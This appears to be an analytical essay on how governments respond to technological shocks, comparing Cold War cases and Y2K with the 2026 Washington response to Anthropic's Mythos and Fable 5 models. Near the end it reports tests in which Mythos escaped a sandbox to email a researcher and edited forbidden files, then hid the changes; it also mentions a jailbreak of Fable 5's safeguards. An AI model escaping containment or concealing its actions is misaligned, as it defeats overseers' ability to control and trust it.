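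The CIA's spies had obtained details of how East German factories were making a form of calcium used to produce uranium metal, but the agency's estimating office didn't take this evidence into account. The information had reached the right agency, but it changed nothing until the first Soviet atomic test.

The test set off a secret argument about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The government's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash program. They weren't sure the bomb was possible, thought the effort would take resources from ordinary atomic bombs, and warned that the new bomb might be a weapon of genocide. According to Time's *THE ATOM*, Truman asked the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program, for written opinions and got two in favor, two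 against and one undecided.

Truman went ahead anyway, on 31 January 1950. Wellerstein (2021) writes in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* that a leak had made the debate public and hurried his decision. Days before deciding, Truman had also learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, had been spying for the Soviets. But fear of the Soviet program might have been enough on its own. Gordon Arneson, who advised the Secretary of State on atomic energy, said in an interview for the Truman Library that he and his colleagues all felt "there really wasn't any choice". He thought the Russians would certainly build the weapon if the United States did not. In March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

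This case doesn't fit well with the idea that governments wait for experts to agree. Experts, including Bush and Oppenheimer, supported the analysis showing that the dust came from a Soviet bomb, but they disagreed about what to do next, and Truman overruled most of his scientific advisers. A government that is afraid of a rival may need scientists only to confirm the threat.

When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, he also ordered a review of national security policy. The review, known as NSC-68, argued in April 1950 for a rapid military buildup. Its supporters wrote it to frighten officials, and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, later said that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". It didn't persuade Truman, who wanted to hold down defense spending and didn't want to raise taxes or cut other programs to pay for a buildup. He asked for a study of what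 it would cost.

NSC-68 might have been shelved if North Korea had not invaded South Korea on 25 June. Acheson said that "Korea saved us." Truman had proposed spending $13 billion on defense in the coming fiscal year, but the country ended up spending $58 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*.

The same officials thus responded to their fear of the Soviet bomb in two very different ways. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb within four months because he could tell an agency to continue work it had already started. He stalled on NSC-68 because it required a lot of taxpayers' money, and he agreed to it only when American soldiers were fighting in Korea. A president who believed everything in *Situational Awareness* could likewise sign orders on security and weapons quickly but ask for another study of the trillion-dollar cluster.

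### Sputnik

Sputnik comes closest to what Aschenbrenner predicts for AI. No one died or had to leak anything, and people with a suitable radio could hear the satellite. It also meets Birkland's definition fairly well. It was sudden and the first of its kind, everyone learned of it at the same time, and it revealed a possible future harm, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city.

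The United States responded to Sputnik in stages. The Soviets launched a second satellite, with a dog aboard, on 3 November 1957. According to NASA, President Eisenhower went on television four days later, showed viewers a nose cone recovered from an American test missile, and announced that James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would join his administration. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, opened hearings on 25 November. On 6 December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed. The Defense Department founded a new research agency, ARPA, on 7 February 1958, according to History of Information's *ARPA is Founded*. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October, three days before the first anniversary of Sputnik's launch.

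Congress did much of this, and both parties took part, even though the President was a Republican and Democrats controlled Congress. Unlike Congress in *AI 2027*, senators had their own evidence, which gave them a reason to hold hearings regardless of what the White House chose to tell them.

It also helped that people had proposals ready. NASA began with the staff and laboratories of an older aircraft research agency, as *50 Years Ago* explains. Federal education funding is an even better example. The Senate had passed education bills in each of the previous three Congresses, but all of them died in the House. On the day Sputnik went up, according to a Senate history quoted by STS Infrastructures, a committee clerk named Stewart McClure wrote to his chairman about those failed bills. McClure suggested presenting education as a defense measure, and the chairman and his coauthor in the House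 renamed their bill the National Defense Education Act, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. It became law on 2 September 1958.

The act offered loans and fellowships to college students and paid to improve teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages (Federal Education Policy's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* lists Russian among the languages). Some of this might have helped produce rocket engineers ten years later, but the act's supporters had wanted federal money for schools long before Sputnik. An alarmed government tends to adopt proposals that already exist, so the response to a leap in AI may depend a good deal on who has already written a bill.

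But when Sputnik launched, the United States was already building missiles and trying to launch a satellite, and officials had treated the Soviet Union as their main enemy for a decade. Birkland (2019) argues that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but don't create new policies by themselves. Similarly, an AI shock would probably have more effect if officials in Washington were already worried about China than if they first had to learn why computing matters.

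The space race later grew much larger. President Kennedy proposed a moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviets put the first person in orbit. This was again a response to a rival's success, not to any harm.

### Y2K

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Nobody knew how badly this would affect banks, power stations and air traffic control. In February 1998 President Clinton created a council to oversee the federal government's repairs. American companies and public agencies together spent roughly $100 billion, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

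People still argue about whether the money was well spent. Countries that did much less also had few serious problems, although some of them used fewer computers or benefited from repairs that American software companies had already made. Either way, governments and companies spent heavily because of a forecast, without a foreign rival pushing them to do it.

Governments had advantages with Y2K that they lack with the warning that an AI system might deceive its makers at some unknown point in the next few years. Everyone knew the date. An engineer could set a computer's clock forward, watch it fail, and fix the fault with ordinary programming. Companies were also protecting their own businesses, so the government mostly had to coordinate them and press them to act. Some narrower AI dangers are more like Y2K. If a new model can find the flaws in a bank's software, the bank can run the model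 itself and repair what it finds.

### Warnings that officials heard and did not act on

People remember successful mobilizations more easily than warnings that led to no action, so a list of famous cases makes governments look more responsive than they are.

In July 2004, federal, state and local officials spent five days on an exercise called Hurricane Pam, which simulated a slow-moving storm flooding New Orleans. Experts broadly agreed about the danger and knew which city was at risk, and the participants were the people who would have to respond. They began planning for evacuation and shelter but hadn't finished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. The exercise informed the officials who took part, but it didn't alarm the public or anyone who controlled a large budget. A private briefing on AI could easily have the same limited effect.

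Warnings about climate change spread widely without leading to an emergency effort. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had already begun. Over the following years most climate scientists came to agree, and economists and engineers proposed many ways to address it. Governments set up a scientific panel and negotiated a series of treaties, but they did not treat the problem as they had treated Sputnik. The change was slow, the costs of acting came before the benefits, and no single country could solve the problem.

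Foreign competition pushed the United States to build the hydrogen bomb and go into space, but it discouraged action on climate change. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 to oppose any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. Senators feared that industries would move abroad.

### What the mobilizations had in common

The United States had **a rival** in every case in which it built a powerful new technology. In September 1941, Conant said of the atomic bomb that "we must do it first", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014). The rival doesn't have to be racing, since German leaders decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, while the American one was still getting started. Y2K shows that a fixed deadline can sometimes mobilize a government without a rival. China is the rival in both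 AI scenarios, and the climate vote suggests that having such a rival makes a government more likely to build AI than to limit it.

A **legible signal** is one that officials can understand without first accepting a theory. Radioactive dust and a satellite overhead are examples. A less obvious one is an estimate of ten kilograms of uranium, which Bush could ask other scientists to check. A model's hacking would also be a legible signal, unlike a claim that AGI is near.

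**Agreement among experts** mattered most on questions of fact. American panels delayed the atomic project until the British report because they doubted a bomb could be ready in time. Truman, however, built the hydrogen bomb over his advisers' objections. Scientists' agreement about climate change was not enough to produce an emergency effort. The government could therefore act on a narrower point that AI experts all accept, such as a model's ability to hack, while they still disagree about superintelligence.

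**What the government did often depended on which proposal was ready.** Edward Teller and other supporters of the hydrogen bomb were already pressing for it when the Soviet test gave them an opportunity, and McClure could draw on three failed education bills. The Project is less ready than either. Aschenbrenner only outlines it, and no agency could carry it out now, whereas the Pentagon already knows how to sign a contract with a technology company or demand better security.

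These patterns come from a handful of cases, most of them American and several from the Cold War, so they are only a rough guide. They make a limited awakening to AI look quite plausible without a disaster, but they give much weaker support for the huge sums in *Situational Awareness*. Among these cases, the Apollo moon program was the largest that began without a war or mass deaths, at about 0.4% of GDP in its peak years. The US government spent on a larger scale only for the Korean War and Covid, when people were already dying.

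## What happened when a real capability jump reached Washington in 2026?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic built an AI model so good at hacking that it alarmed senior American officials, although it had caused no disaster. The officials warned the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model, then argued for eight weeks over an executive order. In June, they forced the company to withdraw its two newest models worldwide for more than two weeks.

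| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February or March | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| By 29 March | Anthropic privately warns officials about a model called Mythos |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview; the Treasury and the Federal Reserve warn bank chief executives |
| 17 April | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, visits the White House |
| 6 May | A presidential adviser suggests approving AI models like drugs |
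| 21 May | President Trump calls off the signing of an executive order |
| 2 June | He signs a similar order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The department lets some American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
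| 30 June | The department lifts the controls; Fable 5 returns the next day |

### Private warnings and a public announcement

Anthropic told the government about Mythos before it told the public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by 29 March the company was privately warning top officials that the unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Fortune had also obtained an unpublished Anthropic post about the model. The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) reported that Anthropic later confirmed it had briefed senior officials across the government before the release.

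Vice President Vance had championed deregulation, telling a Paris summit in early 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He became increasingly concerned about AI after a White House briefing on Anthropic's Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies, and asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. TheWrap dates the call to April, and Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, places it a week before the release, so it probably took place around April 1.

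On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

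### The bank meeting

On the same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chief executives to the Treasury at short notice. They included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). JPMorgan's chief executive could not attend. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew what Mythos and similar models might do and were protecting their systems. Regulators consider all these banks systemically important, which means the failure of any one could damage the whole financial system.

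Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, which makes the summons slightly less dramatic. But officials abroad reacted similarly. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned to meet bank and insurance executives.

None of the flaws Anthropic had described was specific to a financial institution. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Bessent and Powell were therefore acting on a forecast. Acting was also easy, since they only had to pass on a warning to people who had every reason to listen.

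Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold Mythos back until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement presents this as the company's own decision and mentions only "ongoing discussions" with the government. The administration may have been claiming some credit, but either way, the public's main protection against Mythos for the first few weeks was a private company's decision not to sell it.

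### A warning from a blacklisted company

Anthropic was an awkward source for this warning because the government was fighting the company in court. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 but refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. After talks collapsed in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation normally applied to companies linked to foreign adversaries. *AI 2027 Update* (FutureSearch, 2026) dates the designation to February, while *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready* (Bailey, 2026) dates it to March. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal judge blocked the designation, but an appeals court declined in April to suspend it for the time being, so the dispute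 was unresolved when Mythos appeared.

At first, the dispute made it harder for the government to respond. Mythos became a "hot potato" for officials, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), and several people declined to discuss it because of the lawsuits. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which normally helps power companies and water utilities protect themselves, had lost money and staff over the previous year. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still had no access to Mythos, although some other agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

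Bailey calls the designation a "self-inflicted blind spot" because a company has trouble keeping the government informed when the government treats it as a security risk. That slightly overstates the problem, since Anthropic says it briefed CISA anyway. CISA had the warning but lacked the model and many of the people who could have used it.

The White House soon began to make peace with Anthropic. On 17 April, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei, and both sides called the meeting productive. In another Axios *Scoop* (2026), an official said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models. By the end of the month, the White House was drafting an executive action that one source said could help it "save face and bring em back in" (Axios' *Scoop*, 29 April 2026). Trump said he thought the government would get along with the company "just fine".

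### From drug-style approval to a voluntary order

Officials considered several ways to vet new models. The office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. According to one source in Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), this plan was in the works before Mythos, so the new model did not prompt all of the policy. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without the power to block them, while others were considering a formal review. On 5 May, the Commerce Department said that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. CAISI is the renamed AI Safety Institute, which OpenBrain briefs in *AI 2027*.

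The next day, Hassett went much further, saying the White House was studying an order that would require companies to show that potentially dangerous models were safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so this implied a power to block AI models. According to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he also said officials were working on the system almost full time. That evening, Wiles distanced the White House from the idea, saying the administration would empower innovators, not bureaucracy.

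*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes an administration split into two camps. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross thought Mythos had created a national security emergency. David Sacks, who had left his post as the President's AI adviser in March, and his allies in venture capital thought regulation would damage a valuable American industry. Sacks argued that Chinese models would have advanced hacking skills within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of restricting American companies. Within the first camp, Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

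Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch. Between the previous evening and that morning, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks each spoke to him. He called off the ceremony, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead in AI. Yet the draft was voluntary and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Its toughest provision for AI companies gave the government 90 days to examine a model before launch.

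Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed an executive order that Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls nearly identical to the leaked draft. But the early-access period had shrunk to at most 30 days. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), companies can choose to give the government a model before they give it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers, based on classified tests. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate to find and fix software flaws.

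Whether a model is covered depends only on its "advanced cyber capabilities". The scheme would not cover a model that could automate AI research but was mediocre at hacking, even though automated AI research sets off the intelligence explosion in both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*.

The government went from the announcement of Mythos to a signed order in eight weeks, which is fast compared with the four months it took to create the first new agency after Sputnik. But the order was mostly a request to companies and instructions to agencies to improve their own security, and Trump had nearly abandoned it after a few phone calls.

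### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards to block dangerous requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way to get around its safeguards, and Amazon notified Anthropic.

The news reached the cabinet almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day. This account comes from *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), which relies on two people familiar with Amazon. Sy and Hudgins, reporting for PBS, date Jassy's warning to Friday 12 June, but Nolan's version is more detailed and explains why the government acted that Friday.

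That day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and relied on export controls, which restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The government counts giving a foreigner access to such technology as an export, even within the United States. The directive therefore barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind.

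The published evidence looks thin for such a drastic step. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said that other public models could do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS that many outside security experts who had seen Amazon's report also thought the government had overreacted. On 14 June, more than a hundred security and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems.

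The administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, citing Politico.

The directive had some logic behind it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself thought Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 shares the same underlying model, so if people could easily get around its safeguards, they might have something close to Mythos 5. But 90 minutes was not enough time to answer the technical question of whether they could.

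The government already had some of the information it needed. Anthropic says that US officials had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. If Anthropic describes the findings correctly, the department shut down a model whose original safeguards its own testers later praised, and no standing process required anyone to consult those testers first.

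After two weeks of daily talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Officials spent the following months working out what to do about other models.

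### What alarmed them

Bessent was involved in nearly every step. He called in the banks, met Amodei, pushed for the executive order and heard from Jassy. Part of the reason was a fear about payments. Banks worried that an outage would leave them unable to send money, and threats to the country's payment systems helped trigger Bessent's concern about AI, according to Mueller (2026) in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*.

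The fear about payments helps explain why a danger without victims got so much attention. Unlike most others Mythos threatened, banks could picture exactly what they would lose and had a cabinet secretary responsible for them. If the model had mainly threatened small-town water utilities, those utilities would have had to rely on CISA, which had fewer staff than before and no access to Mythos.

Some officials had also changed their minds about how fast AI was improving. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who co-wrote the administration's AI plan, told The Hill that people in the government were realizing that progress had not leveled off, though some of them had predicted the previous summer that it would. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that visible leaps change minds. But the officials only had to believe that Mythos could break into computers and that similar models would follow, without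 first agreeing that AGI was near.

Demonstrations helped too. In a closed-door session, Anthropic told Mythos to find a flaw in a banking system, presumably a mock one, and withdraw money from accounts. Mythos did so, then fixed the flaw. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told Punchbowl News, "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," as quoted in The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026). Aschenbrenner predicts demonstrations like this without explaining who would stage them, and in this case the company that built the model did.

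Garbarino's remarks are better evidence of how such a demonstration affects a legislator than of what caused the directive, since they appeared on 28 June, more than two weeks after it. Garbarino wanted Congress to act but admitted he didn't know what the answer was. He praised Trump's order and backed a bill two colleagues had already proposed, which fits the historical pattern of alarmed politicians adopting proposals that already exist. He also said 95% of his colleagues didn't understand what was going on.

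Jassy's phone call explains the timing of the directive much better than the alarm behind it, because Bessent had already been worried for more than two months. Without the call, Anthropic might have quietly fixed the jailbreak, and there might have been no directive. But an anxious official would probably have heard about some other jailbreak before long. Albergotti (2026) observes in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that every AI model so far has been jailbroken.

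Amazon develops its own models, but it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and was a launch partner for Mythos, so Jassy was not simply informing on a competitor. According to Nolan's sources, he told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. He was credible partly because he had money to lose. The British scientists who convinced Vannevar Bush about the atomic bomb were credible for a similar reason: they were not asking for American funding.

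The two sharpest policy changes both followed phone calls from business leaders. Trump dropped the order in May after hearing from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, and the administration imposed the controls in June, a day after hearing from Jassy. Officials were alarmed for good reasons, but their decisions on a given day depended heavily on who had called.

Other causes may have mattered more than the public record suggests. Security agencies were growing uneasy as Anthropic gave Mythos to more organizations, including about 150 in early June. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reported on 24 June that the model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computers during a test. If officials knew of that result before 12 June, it might have frightened them more than anything Amazon found.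 Officials were also reportedly concerned that a group with links to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

### Publicity and the feud

A skeptic could say that Anthropic frightened Washington to promote itself. Announcing that a product is too powerful to sell flatters the company that made it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Görgen notes that its quarterly lobbying spending had risen from $360,000 to $1.6 million in a year. One official complained in April that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that after the June directive, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering".

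Anthropic chose when and how to present Mythos, and the publicity may have made officials pay attention sooner, but people outside the company could check many of its claims. The maintainers of OpenBSD and other software patched the flaws Anthropic had reported, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. According to Bailey, Mozilla said its Firefox team had used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. The independent software developer Simon Willison thought the restricted release sounded necessary. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

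The other suspicion, that the administration was punishing Anthropic for defying the Pentagon, is a poor explanation of what happened in April. People familiar with the bank meeting told Bloomberg that Powell took part because of the risk to the financial system, and that the meeting had nothing to do with the feud. The Federal Reserve had no quarrel with Anthropic. In the following weeks, much of the government moved closer to the company because agencies feared Mythos and wanted to use the model to protect themselves.

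The feud is a more plausible influence on the events of June. Nolan reports that it had made Trump's technology advisers more hostile to Anthropic. They might have given more than 90 minutes to a company they liked. The directive also applied to only one company, even though Jassy had said he was worried about all of them.

But OpenAI, which was on better terms with the Pentagon, was soon also limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 26 June that he didn't think the process was ideal. The difference between the two cases may be that OpenAI agreed when officials asked, while Anthropic refused and received an order. Officials might also have made the request to OpenAI partly to look fair after their treatment of Anthropic. Most likely, they were really worried about hacking, and their bad relationship with Anthropic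 made their response to it faster and harsher.

### Compared with the briefing in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain briefs officials on Agent-2 in February 2027, and the model's hacking ability impresses them most. Anthropic gave its briefings by the end of March 2026, almost eleven months earlier, and made its public announcement ten months before the fictional briefing. *AI 2027* was also right about the source of the skill. In the scenario, training an AI to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. FutureSearch points out that Anthropic's security researchers likewise attributed Mythos's abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. FutureSearch had contributed forecasts to *AI 2027* and found the scenario farfetched when it came out.

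The biggest difference from AI 2027 is that Anthropic announced Mythos publicly. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret, so Congress and the public depend on a leak. In 2026, newspapers described Mythos the day it was announced, more than 50 organizations had access to it, and the Bank of Canada was discussing it with lenders three days later. Yet Garbarino estimated that nearly all his colleagues were still confused in late June. Publishing the evidence removed the need for a whistleblower, but legislators still needed the time and interest to understand it.

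Secrecy wouldn't have lasted long anyway, because OpenAI caught up with Mythos in about a month. An official who missed Anthropic's briefing would soon have heard the same news from OpenAI.

*AI 2027* also places the informed officials in different offices. Its fifty informed officials include people from the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agency but nobody from the Treasury, which did much of the pushing in 2026. That year, the cybersecurity agency was short of staff, and Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court. The President in the scenario trusts OpenBrain and mostly protects it, whereas the real administration had blacklisted Anthropic before the warning.

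The June directive was harsher than the contract changes that follow the fictional briefing. The real government shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users, without a theft to prompt it. By that measure, for 18 days at least, officials were more alert to AI than *AI 2027* predicted.

Officials in Washington, however, were concerned mainly about hacking. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers put Mythos in a restricted environment and told it to try to get out. It reached the internet and emailed a researcher. In another test, it edited files it wasn't supposed to touch and then, without being told to, hid the changes. FutureSearch sees an early resemblance to Agent-2, the AI 2027 model that might be able to escape and survive on its own. On 10 June, Amodei asked for mandatory tests of whether people could lose control of AI systems and whether the systems could automate AI research.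 Trump's executive order of 2 June covers neither.

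## Can intelligence reports and leaked documents move a government?

Intelligence reports and leaked documents can both move a government, but they do so through different people. A secret report reaches a few security officials. These officials can act quickly and in private, and they mostly use the report to speed up work they had already planned. When a document leaks, voters and legislators see it, and the legislators hold hearings and draft bills but don't often pass them.

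### A secret about encryption

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the US Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had told them about "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They didn't reveal what the companies had found. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Yet the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption.

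Encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so the United States was already switching to "post-quantum" methods designed to resist one. In June, Trump had signed an order giving agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The NSA is hurrying because adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later.

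*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. In *AI 2027*, Washington withholds information about its best models from Britain for months, so the real alliance worked somewhat better here than the fictional one.

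The NSA probably didn't need to trust the companies much to believe them, because it employs many mathematicians who can check whether a way of breaking a code works. But everyone outside the agencies has to take the warning on trust. A company that supplies equipment to the military must now spend money replacing it without knowing which encryption method is in danger. Some engineers are also wary of the NSA's advice on encryption, because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013 indicating that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards.

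The secrecy also caused confusion. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the warning was about that attack. Whitehouse said the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark". The NSA had signed the reassuring statement too, and had addressed its more urgent advice mainly to people who run classified networks, but *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented it as disagreeing with the rest of the government about the urgency. Readers who couldn't see the evidence had no easy way to reconcile the two messages.

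The disclosure's public effect was modest. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat, and Britain kept its existing target of 2030 for its highest-priority systems. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister's office agreed with the American assessment. But Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that the deadlines "aren't optional". Officials were thus treating the news as a reason to finish an encryption upgrade, which they could do without changing their minds about AI. The MAUD report on the atomic bomb also passed secretly between the two allies, but it led to a vast new program because it described a weapon they could build. The agencies may have done more in secret than they announced.

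### Stolen code and copied answers

In both scenarios, officials react strongly when they discover Chinese theft. The best-documented real case involves a Google engineer who uploaded AI code disguised as notes. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The government punished one employee but didn't take over security at the AI companies, unlike in *AI 2027*, where it begins to do so after the theft of Agent-2.

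Chinese companies can also copy American AI without stealing any files. In "distillation", a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation also helped Anthropic's case for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which it had long supported. In April, the White House's science office accused Chinese organizations of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to share information with the affected companies.

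Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is less likely to alarm a government than other kinds of espionage. Nobody breaks into a building, many of the individual questions look innocent, and the copier gets an imitation of the model rather than its weights. The government's natural response is to help companies detect suspicious accounts, a much smaller step than nationalizing them.

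Suspicion about access to Mythos 5 may have had a larger effect than the proven theft from Google. It isn't clear how much the reported worry about a group with links to China contributed to the June ban on foreign users. If it mattered, this was presumably because officials had spent two months hearing how dangerous Mythos was.

### From a leak to a law

Unlike an intelligence report, a leaked document is open to anyone, but its readers can rarely check whether it is complete, and the organization that wrote it usually disputes what it means.

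In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft post about Mythos, and Fortune reported on it. Nobody had much reason to doubt the draft was genuine, although a skeptic could dismiss it as advertising. It gave the public more than a week's notice of the model. But senior officials were already getting private briefings, so the leak probably did little to alert the government, except perhaps by making the subject harder for unbriefed officials to ignore.

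The Facebook documents of 2021 are a better test, because the company wanted to keep them private. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages and gave them to the Wall Street Journal and the authorities. The documents included internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Facebook replied that reporters had misrepresented the research. Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee that October, and senators of both parties praised her.

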